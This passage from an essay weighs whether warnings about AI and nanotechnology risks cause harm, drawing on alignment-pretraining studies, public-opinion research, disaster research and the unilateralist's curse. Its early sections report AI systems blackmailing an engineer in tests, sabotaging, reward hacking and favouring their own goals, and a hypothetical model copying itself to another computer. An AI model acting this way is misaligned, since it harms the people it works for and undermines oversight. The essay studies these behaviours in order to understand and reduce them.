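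Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the first controlled test of the idea. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. That is far smaller than the leading systems. The main training text was the same kind of web writing for all four, about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), but the researchers varied what it contained about AI:

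- One model learned from ordinary web text.
- For another, they removed most writing about AI and about evil machines, which made up roughly 9% of the documents.
- The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented articles, lectures and stories. In one set, AI systems facing important decisions behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good action and a tempting bad one. In one, the model had to choose whether to design its successor to follow the developers' goals or its own. The invented documents covered the situations in questions based on articles and similar sources, but not in those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

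| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 31% suggests that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed news, novels and research together, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from warnings. Adding stories of bad behaviour had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The large improvement from stories of good behaviour is much more convincing.

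Much of that improvement survived post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action on 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added such stories only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted.

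These models answered multiple-choice questions and took no actions. The cost of training also limited the researchers to one run of each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Tests on larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported tests of the same documents on a more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers added 230,000 of the good or bad documents after ordinary pretraining, then trained the model to reason but gave it no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps between them.

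The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. Models that had read about good or bad AI scored about the same on most conversation tests, and on one the model with the bad examples did better. When the models acted as agents, neither differed significantly from a model that had read no extra documents. In a version of the blackmail test, the good examples helped more than the bad ones, but both models behaved better than one that had read neither. OpenAI suggested that reading about the problem at all may have made the model more likely to recognize it. These results count against the simple idea that a model imitates whatever it reads about AI. The study was not an exact replication, because the documents came after pretraining, and there may have been too few of them.

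Anthropic blamed online text more directly. The Next Web (2026) quotes its researchers as believing that the source of Claude's blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's own study (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), reports that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of the model using tools to act. The researchers think that, in an unfamiliar situation, Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining, which it most likely learned from science fiction.

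There is some evidence that stories about bad AI contributed to the blackmail seen in tests. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it had stopped playing the character that safety training had taught it. The blackmail rate also fell from 65% to 19% when a model was trained on stories of admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. This shows that good stories can reduce blackmail, but not that bad stories caused it, since the model may never have learned what to do in that situation because of a gap in its safety training.

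Two other studies show that the remedy can be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading runs. The researchers first trained a model on documents about AI systems that follow a fair-minded charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the charter and saving money later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour the cheaper crew cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

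In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) wrote documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to score well) as acceptable. They hoped that a model that later learned to cheat would not take this as a reason to misbehave more widely. The model approved of reward hacking, but its wider behaviour still became much worse after it learned to cheat. Their results suggest that new documents can create new associations fairly reliably but do not easily replace those a model already has.

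These results give mixed evidence on whether warnings about AI influence how models behave. If a few later examples can override millions of words of earlier training text, old text about dangerous AI may matter little once developers have trained a model thoroughly. But associations from ordinary text can also persist through later training, and developers cannot prepare a model for every situation.

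### Changing the training text

Developers can respond without asking anyone to stop writing. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Adding the examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when they were added only in the last 1% of base training. Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind the study, reports that leading AI companies have adopted its work.

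Kutasov and colleagues got the best results from examples that explained why an action was right. They trained Claude on conversations in which it advised people about difficult ethical choices. This improved its behaviour in the tests as much as training on a set 28 times larger, in which an AI resisted temptations like those in the tests.

Tice and colleagues still think filtering training text is useful in some cases. Detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching it. This is a data hazard in which the dangerous reader is the AI, and leaving such details out would reduce the hazard without hiding them from human researchers.

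If every researcher stopped warning about AI, it would do little by comparison, because decades of films and novels would still be in the training text. People writing good examples also need the warnings, because many of those examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, and someone has to think of that action first. Anthropic found a gap in its safety training partly by running the blackmail tests, and OpenAI could use the same scenario on its own model because Anthropic had published it.

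## How the public responds to warnings about new technology

Social scientists have found little panic in public reactions to nanotechnology, AI and sudden disasters, although people who decide what to publish about a dangerous technology often assume that the public will panic or badly misunderstand it. Researchers know less about misunderstanding, because most of their surveys measure how worried people are, not whether they have the facts right.

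### How values shaped opinions of nanotechnology

In December 2006 the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues surveyed 1,862 American adults. Their article *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) tested the "familiarity hypothesis", the idea that people will support nanotechnology more as they learn about it. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) gives the results in more detail.

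About 350 of the participants read two short paragraphs before giving their opinions. One described benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, better sunscreen and new medical treatments. The other described possible risks, such as harm from breathing in nanomaterials and the use of invisible monitoring devices. The rest read nothing. Neither paragraph mentioned self-replicating machines, so the experiment can't show how people react to the idea of grey goo.

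Reading the paragraphs made no significant difference overall. Among people who read nothing, 53% thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 36% thought the opposite. Among those who read the paragraphs, the figures were 57% and 38%.

But people's views moved in different directions depending on their values. The researchers had measured whether participants were individualists, who dislike interference with markets and personal choice, or communitarians, who put collective interests first. They had also measured whether participants favoured clear lines of authority or were egalitarians. The table gives each group's average rating on a four-point scale, where a higher number means greater benefits relative to risks.

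| Values | Read nothing | Read balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarian | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarian | 2.67 | 2.58 |

These shifts are small, and only the difference between individualists and communitarians was statistically significant by the usual standard. Kahan and Rejeski describe a clear split, in which people who were both individualist and hierarchical saw mainly benefits after reading, while people with the opposite values on both scales saw mainly risks. They attribute this to people finding it easier to believe that something they admire is also safe. Individualists admire commerce, and a new technological danger would be a reason to regulate it.

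Both groups may have understood what they read, since two people can understand every sentence and still disagree about whether better sunscreen is worth an uncertain risk to the lungs. The result resembles Bostrom's ideological hazard in one way, because the effect of accurate information depended on what the reader already believed.

The experiment also casts doubt on the familiarity hypothesis. Among participants who had already heard "some" about nanotechnology, 80% thought its benefits were greater than its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. But new information did not make people more favourable on average. Kahan and Rejeski conclude that people inclined to like nanotechnology are probably the ones who choose to learn about it.

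### The outcry that never came

More than six years after Bill Joy's essay and four years after *Prey*, 53% of participants in the same survey had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology and another 28% had heard "just a little". Some may have known a story about a swarm of tiny machines without connecting it to the word "nanotechnology". Even so, most Americans had barely heard of the field, so the scare that had worried industry and politicians in 2003 had clearly not turned them against it.

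Nanotechnology "never provoked the public outcry that academics anticipated", according to Nerlich's (2018) blog post *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*. Many academics had expected a repeat of the public fight over genetically modified food. Scientists and governments had put a lot of work into talking to the public, and Nerlich left open whether people stayed calm because of this work or in spite of it.

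A simpler explanation is that most people weren't paying attention. Priest (2009) argued in *Risk Communication for Nanobiotechnology* that people constantly choose which problems to think about, and put bills, traffic and children before technologies whose risks are distant and uncertain. She thought society was then playing down the risks of nanotechnology, not exaggerating them.

Andrew Maynard, who worked on nanotechnology safety for the US government, and a fellow scholar of innovation argue in The Conversation that the fear of a backlash was well grounded. They point to street protests, objections from groups such as Friends of the Earth, and the bombing campaign against researchers. They believe the field did well because it consulted widely and early. Consultation may have reassured some campaigners, but it cannot have reached many of the people who had never heard of nanotechnology.

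The public's calm about nanotechnology is a poor guide to how people will react to AI, because far more people know about and use AI. In 2018, Nerlich already suspected that awareness of AI was quite high and saw opposing camps of enthusiasts and alarmists forming.

### Warnings of AI catastrophe and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

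The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

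This is good evidence that a person can worry about both. It is much weaker evidence about governments and funders, which have limited time and money and may have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, makes this point and cites other scholars who argue that official agendas can obscure documented harms.

Longer warnings can change opinions more noticeably. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI. This part of the study compared the same people before and after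 reading and had no control group.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

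The audience members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Their estimates were also far above the median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. That does not prove the audience wrong, because Kestin and Soares told them to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, AI had advanced a great deal since 2023, and nobody knows the true probability.

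The rise in confidence is more worrying. After about an hour with one advocate and one questioner, people who had known little about the subject became more confident in their answers by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An hour is seldom long enough for people to find the flaws in an argument they have just learned.

### What polls about AI measure

Polls regularly find that many people fear AI. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026).

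Poll results depend heavily on how pollsters phrase the question, whom they ask and when, as GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* explains. For example, Kestin and Soares compare responses to the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

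Public fear of AI is less pressing than polls can make it seem. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in the study's own survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People who tell pollsters that AI frightens them may seldom think about it.

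None of these figures measures misreading. A person who calls AI extremely risky may be thinking of unemployment, fraud or extinction, and may have good reasons. How frightened people are doesn't show whether they have the facts right, so a pollster looking for misreadings would have to ask factual questions, such as whether the engineer Claude threatened in Anthropic's blackmail test was a real person.

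Hou and colleagues did test whether people understood what they read, but only to screen out careless participants. They excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of the nine questions correctly. Three of the 100 people who read the catastrophe articles failed, compared with 63 of the 400 who read neutral articles about language models. These results suggest that nearly everyone can follow a frightening article when they have to read it properly. They don't show that warnings are easier to understand than neutral articles, because the two groups had different articles and questions.

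The screening also limits the experiment's findings, because excluding people who failed the test removed those most likely to have misread the articles. The results describe how accurate understanding changes opinion, so they may not apply to ordinary newspaper readers, some of whom misunderstand what they read.

### Research on panic

Studies of disasters give little support to the idea that bad news causes panic. In *Panic* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed about fifty years of research on fires, floods, earthquakes and bombing raids. People in these disasters felt terror but rarely lost control, and they usually helped those around them. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that he could cite very few cases of panic, all marginal, from nearly 700 field studies.

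One of Clarke's examples is a 1977 fire at a Kentucky nightclub that killed 165 people. When staff told customers to leave, most lined up calmly at the exits, and some pushing and screaming began only when smoke and flames entered the room. Clarke believes that more people would have survived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner, so a warning that is too gentle can also lead to deaths.

Officials often expect panic anyway. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the company's representatives did not tell the public or even government officials how serious it was, because they wanted to limit "panic and concern". Clarke argues that this habit destroys trust. The US Army, for example, had promised that no chemical agents would escape while it destroyed its old weapons. After some did escape, many people stopped believing its assurances and might not believe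 it in a real emergency.

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that people in power fear panic and can also cause it or panic themselves. They drew partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States and called their argument "evocative, not definitive". Sandman and Lanard (2003), who advised governments on communicating about risk, coined the phrase "panic panic" for officials' alarm when they misjudge how the public is reacting. They thought, based on experience rather than an experiment, that a warning has to frighten people somewhat to work.

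The research has limits even for disasters. Clarke admits that without a full survey of disasters there is no statistical proof that panic is rare. Much of the evidence also comes from survivors, who may prefer to remember themselves as calm and helpful.

These findings are even harder to apply to advanced AI or molecular manufacturing. People in a burning building can see the danger, have an exit to walk towards and are surrounded by others who need help, whereas someone reading about AI at home has no immediate danger to escape. An overreaction might instead mean years of dread, support for a badly designed law or, in very rare cases, an attack. Clarke accepts that societies have overreacted to scares about witches, drugs and sex, which spread mostly through talk. Those scares are a closer comparison for AI than a nightclub fire, and the evidence from disasters does not rule out a similar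 overreaction to AI.

### Wording and error

Human-like language about AI made little difference to readers' opinions in an experiment by Hou and colleagues, although many critics blame such language for false beliefs about AI. The 718 participants read one of two versions of the same articles. In one version, for example, nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions. Any effect might grow with years of exposure. The articles were also neutral explanations, so the experiment does not show whether a word like "blackmail" misleads people in a warning.

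The subject of a message seems to matter more. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four, drawn from 18 short messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. This is useful to campaigners, but a compelling message can still mislead. The researchers accept that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, but they recommend such stories because they get people's attention.

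Framing can also change which policies people support. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Messages about AI's environmental benefits made participants more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. AI can both save energy and use a great deal of it, so a message about only one of these effects can be accurate but incomplete.

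In a second nanotechnology experiment, Kahan's team came closer to showing that people were making an error. About 1,600 people read versions of a newspaper article that gave the same balanced information but stressed different uses in the headline and the opening and closing paragraphs. People saw nanotechnology as riskier when the article was about defending against chemical and biological weapons (an average of 3.26 on a six-point scale) than when it was about consumer goods (3.06). The researchers suspect that fear of the weapons made people more afraid of the technology meant to stop them. If so, a speaker who tries to reassure people by describing the dangers a technology could prevent may make them more afraid of it.

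The choice of speaker can reduce disagreement. In another of the team's experiments, participants read arguments from invented experts and tended to side with the one who seemed to share their values, whatever that expert said. When each side included experts with different values, the participants' opinions moved closer together. This is probably the most useful result for anyone planning a public debate about AI, although the opinion people converge on may be false.

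Telling frightened people what they can do can also backfire. Kahan and Rejeski describe an experiment in which people read the same scientific information about global warming with different solutions attached. Individualists were more likely to accept the science when the proposed solution was nuclear power than when it was stricter pollution rules. Those who read about pollution rules were less likely to believe that the planet was warming than individualists who had read no scientific information. A warning about AI that ends with a call for a ban could have the same effect on people who dislike regulation. A warning that offers several possible responses might avoid this, but none of these experiments tested one.

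There is even less evidence that stating uncertainty works. There are still good reasons to do it, since it is honest and readers who never see a probability have to guess one. None of these researchers compared a warning that gave its odds and conditions with one that left them out, then checked what readers believed had happened. Even if stating uncertainty works on people who read the statement, many will never see it, because news stories often omit such caveats.

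## Whether the severity of the harm justifies special care

The main argument for special care in public statements about advanced AI and molecular manufacturing rests on how much could go wrong. It has three premises:

- A misreading of such a statement could contribute to very large harm.
- Care costs little compared with that harm.
- Anyone who can cheaply reduce the risk of very large harm to others ought to do so.

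If all three premises are true, speakers should take more care with these subjects than with most others. Few people would dispute the last premise, which drivers act on when they slow down near schools. The first two are less certain.

Bostrom supports part of the first premise. He wrote that dangers that could end humanity can deserve substantial concern even if they are very unlikely and very remote, and he did not think the dangers of AI and nanotechnology were clearly unlikely or clearly remote. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, apply similar reasoning to published research. They compare a new type of botulinum toxin, which might at worst have become a terrorist weapon, with an Australian experiment on mousepox that raised the possibility of a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. Releasing such a virus could threaten civilisation, so they think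 publishing that kind of result may need stronger justification. They also treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

Public concern about a weapon has sometimes encouraged an enemy to seek it. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western countries renounced biological weapons, Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and developed its own. Al-Qaeda began its bioterrorism programme after learning that the United States feared one. Neither Japan nor al-Qaeda seems to have misread anything, so these are cases of misuse. There is less evidence that a misreading can do harm on that scale. This would most likely happen through governments' false beliefs about their rivals, because fear between two governments can start a war, which would kill far more people than one frightened person could.

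### From better wording to silence

Whether care is cheap depends on how much of it the speaker takes. Imagine that an AI company's new model has tried, during a test, to copy itself to another computer. The company has several options:

- Better wording: it puts "in a test" in the headline and avoids words such as "escape" that suggest a film plot.
- Added context: it explains how often the model did this, under what conditions, and what the test could not show.
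- A chosen audience: it tells only people who can use the finding, such as other developers and government testers.
- Delay: it publishes the finding later, perhaps once it has a fix.
- Silence: it never publishes the finding.

Improving the wording takes an hour of someone's time, while staying silent could deprive the world of a warning it needed. The second premise is therefore nearly always true of better wording but often false of silence.

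Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. Information can be so beneficial that society produces too little of it even when the hazards are counted, and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. People can also tolerate a risk or insure against it. For hazards that do require action, he listed several steps milder than censorship, such as putting less effort into a line of research or choosing a better format for the results.

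*Information hazards: why you should care and what you can do*, by Convergence Analysis, proposes a quick way to decide when to worry. Information deserves serious thought if it is both potent, meaning that it could affect many people severely or for a long time, and rare, meaning that few others have it or will soon find it. The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is potent but no longer rare, so controlling uranium makes more sense than hiding the fact.

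By this test, there is little point in withholding general warnings about AI or self-replicating machines, which have been public for decades. A new result about a particular model is different, because only its developer may know it at first. However, the test is less helpful for judging the risk of misreading, because even a familiar idea can mislead people in a new form. Before Anthropic published its blackmail tests, many people had heard that AI might turn on its makers, but the 84% figure was new, and that was the part readers misunderstood.

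### A formula and an example

A simple formula can help a speaker compare the options:

Value of speaking = *B* − *p* × *q* × *H*

*B* is the benefit if people understand the statement and respond sensibly, *p* is the chance of a serious misreading, *q* is the chance that someone then acts on it harmfully, and *H* is the size of the harm.

Suppose the company's warning is worth 100 points if everyone who needs it hears it. A misreading that spreads has a 1% chance of causing 100,000 points of harm, which averages to 1,000 points per misreading. The table compares four options, then repeats the calculation for a warning worth ten times as much. All the numbers are invented.

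| Option | Share of benefit gained | Chance of misreading | Expected harm | Value if warning is worth 100 | Value if warning is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare announcement | 100% | 30% | 300 | −200 | 700 |
| Announcement with context | 100% | 5% | 50 | 50 | 950 |
| Briefing for chosen experts | 70% | 1% | 10 | 60 | 690 |
| Silence | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the warning is worth 100 points, the private briefing is slightly better than the announcement with context, and a bare announcement is worse than silence. When it is worth 1,000, the announcement with context is clearly best, silence is worst, and even a bare announcement is better than the briefing. With these numbers, the company should choose the announcement with context over the briefing whenever the warning is worth more than about 133 points.

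Here, an announcement with context is always better than one without it, because both bring the same benefit. This would not hold if context made people stop reading, but in the trial with British press offices, more cautious press releases received as much coverage as the others.

The result depends heavily on *q*, which nobody knows. If the chance of harmful action were 0.01% instead of 1%, even the bare announcement would cause only 3 points of expected harm, and careful wording would hardly matter. The formula also leaves out harm done by people who understand the warning correctly, such as a government that decides to race for the technology. A speaker who expects such harm should subtract it too.

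### The unilateralist's curse

The table gives silence a value of zero, which assumes that everyone who knows the finding stays silent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is unlikely. Suppose ten parties know something that would be better kept private. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%.

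In general, if each of *N* parties has a chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance that someone makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This can happen even if the parties are unselfish and not optimistic on average. Each makes an honest estimate, some estimates are too high, and the party with the highest one decides for everybody. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may similarly have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

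One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits could do little harm. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a harder case. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody. He told colleagues when war broke out because he feared a German bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

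The 40% figure depends on the parties making independent mistakes. If all ten relied on the same misleading report, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone published would be closer to 5%. For most real groups, the chance is probably somewhere in between.

Leaks change the comparison in the table. Suppose ten employees know about the company's test, and each has a 5% chance of releasing a bare version of the finding. If the warning is worth 100 points, silence is worth about −80 instead of zero. Ten outside experts who are equally likely to leak would reduce the value of the private briefing from 60 points to about −44. The public announcement with context, still worth 50, becomes the best option.

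### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position lower their willingness to act alone by just enough to remove the group's bias. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

The parties can discuss their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. This may reveal a mistake, but people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sharing the information may also be what they disagree about.

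A party can instead correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision to publish matters only if everyone else has decided not to, so it should estimate the information's value on the assumption that it is the most optimistic party. In the paper's example, a lone party should act whenever it expects any benefit. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. People rarely have such precise numbers, but they can still require a larger expected benefit when many others could publish the same information.

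The parties can also keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to willingness to publish. More sensible rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, to publish only if a majority would probably agree. With ten parties and a 5% chance of error each, at least six would have to be wrong for a majority to approve publication. If their errors were independent, the chance of that would be about three in a million.

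It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the work was a bad idea may never have learned how to do it. The result may also affect millions of people who had no vote. A vote among AI developers on what to tell the public about AI would have both faults.

### When one party can block a warning

The same arithmetic applies to wrongly withholding information when everyone has to agree. If ten reviewers must all approve a needed warning, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, someone will block it about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A company that gives every department a veto to prevent careless publication therefore increases the risk of blocking needed warnings,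 while a majority vote reduces both risks.

Any one of thousands of people can publish an alarming speculation about AI, while publishing important test results often requires approval from several people inside one company. The public may therefore hear too many careless warnings and too few informed ones.

The principle of conformity also seems to imply that some admired people acted wrongly. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its objection on this concession.

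They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a wider vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. They also argue that scholars in the past often deferred too much, so the curse may have helped by pushing them towards independence, but that science now rewards originality.

Another reply is that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good. Ellsberg's colleagues had careers and security clearances to protect, so their silence was weak evidence that a leak would be harmful. Employees of AI companies may likewise keep quiet about a danger because they fear losing their jobs. Someone thinking of speaking out should ask how many colleagues know the same facts and why they have said nothing.

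### The cost of silence

The most direct objection to the argument from severity is that silence also does more harm when the danger is severe. Lewis and colleagues give an example from 2013, when scientists reported a new botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not work against it. They withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was available, but this also severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

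Silence can also let dangerous work continue. In a post on hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe a graduate student who mentioned in 1972 that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist reminded her supervisor, Paul Berg, that the virus caused tumours in small animals. Her laboratory had not fully considered the danger until then.

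The severity of a possible AI catastrophe cannot by itself show that silence is better, because greater severity is likely to increase both the benefit of a warning and the harm from a misreading. A good warning could help prevent the catastrophe, and a misunderstood one could help cause it. In the worked example, multiplying both the benefit and the harm by ten leaves the four options in the same order.

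The severity of the possible harm is a strong reason to speak carefully, though it is a poor guide to whether to speak at all. Adding context to the bare announcement gains 250 points in the original example, and 2,500 if the possible harm is ten times greater.

### Very small chances of vast harm

Multiplying the severity of a harm by its probability gives no useful answer when there is no evidence for the probability, because if the harm is large enough, almost any chance of it seems to justify almost any precaution. Suppose someone claims that a lecture on nanotechnology has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the deaths of all eight billion people on Earth. That amounts to eight expected deaths, which sounds like a good reason to cancel the lecture. Someone else could claim, also without evidence, that cancelling it has the same chance of stopping a student from saving the world.

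Speakers shouldn't ignore every small risk, because there is good evidence for some of them. Airlines take great care over faults that would bring down far fewer than one flight in a million, and they have records of how such faults cause crashes. Similarly, a speaker should be able to describe how a particular statement could lead to harm, with some evidence for each step. This standard may miss a disaster unlike any before it, but without such a standard an anxious person could forbid any statement.

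Small but plausible risks can justify small precautions. In a 2017 podcast quoted in a comment on Convergence Analysis's post, the researcher Andrew Critch discussed what someone should do after discovering that human-level AI is likely within ten years. He advised asking three trusted people to consider the consequences for a day or three, then gradually telling more people, rather than immediately writing a blog post. Critch thought this worth doing even for an idea with a 1% chance of threatening human extinction. If a hundred people each released such an idea and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one led to disaster would be about 63%.

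Delaying a forecast by a few days does so little damage that the exact probability of severe harm hardly matters. A 1% chance of such harm would be a much weaker reason for hiding the forecast for years, because governments might need that time to prepare.

### Who benefits from secrecy

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, an adviser to the Foresight Institute, made a well-known case against secrecy in his essay *The Weapon of Openness* (1989). The title comes from Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He argued that in a long peacetime rivalry, a democracy gains more strength from being open than its enemies gain from what they learn.

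He argues that people improve technology by trying unexpected ideas and getting rid of mistakes, and that secrecy makes both harder. An inventor whose superiors reject an idea cannot easily take it elsewhere. Some mistakes also survive because powerful people have staked their money or reputation on them, and no outsider knows enough to object.

Kantrowitz also thought secrecy corrupts. In secret organisations, access to deeper secrets brings status and power, so insiders regard publication as dangerous. He quoted a 1982 order by President Reagan that forbade officials to classify information in order to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment. He thought the order read like a guide to how officials abuse secrecy.

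He accepted some secrets, such as the positions of submarines. He thought secrecy could work briefly in wartime, before a new organisation could become corrupt. He proposed running open research alongside secret programmes in peacetime. In missile defence, the design of a particular decoy warhead would stay secret, but anyone could study the science of telling decoys from real warheads. He named AI and nanotechnology among the technologies that would require much more openness.

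The essay gives few examples and admits that researchers like its author are biased towards openness. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a generally sympathetic review, leaves open whether the argument is true and notes that private companies often develop successful products in secret. A commenter added that the US National Security Agency and defence contractors didn't seem to get dramatically worse between the 1950s and the 1980s, despite their secrecy. If the drawbacks of secrecy stay roughly constant instead of growing, secrecy may sometimes be worthwhile.

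Kantrowitz's suspicion of insiders is more convincing than his theory of inevitable decline. An AI company that hides an alarming test result to avoid a public panic also avoids bad publicity and perhaps regulation, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. The research on disasters suggests that panic is rare, which further weakens the excuse.

Crawford and colleagues describe a similar problem among people who discuss biological risks. Someone calls a subject an information hazard and the discussion ends, because explaining the hazard might spread it. A commenter who works in the field replied that experts often stay quiet for fear that a clumsy remark will offend officials whose help they need. This caution may be sensible, but it is a much weaker reason for silence than preventing a catastrophe, and people should not confuse the two.

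### Suppression and unwanted attention

Attempts to hide something can make it famous, as the British government found with *Spycatcher*. Crawford and colleagues think more people probably know that the smallpox genome is public from efforts to suppress it than from looking for it. Lewis and colleagues add that enemies learn which methods experts fear most when people argue publicly over whether a paper should have been published.

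The evidence for this effect is lopsided, because people hear about failed attempts to suppress information and seldom about successful ones. A scientist who decides not to write down an idea attracts no attention. This is a reason to decide early, and Lewis and colleagues recommend considering the hazards before the research begins rather than when the paper is about to appear.

That advice comes too late for general warnings about AI and grey goo. If a prominent AI company suddenly stopped discussing catastrophic risk, journalists would ask why, and some people would conclude that it had found something terrible.

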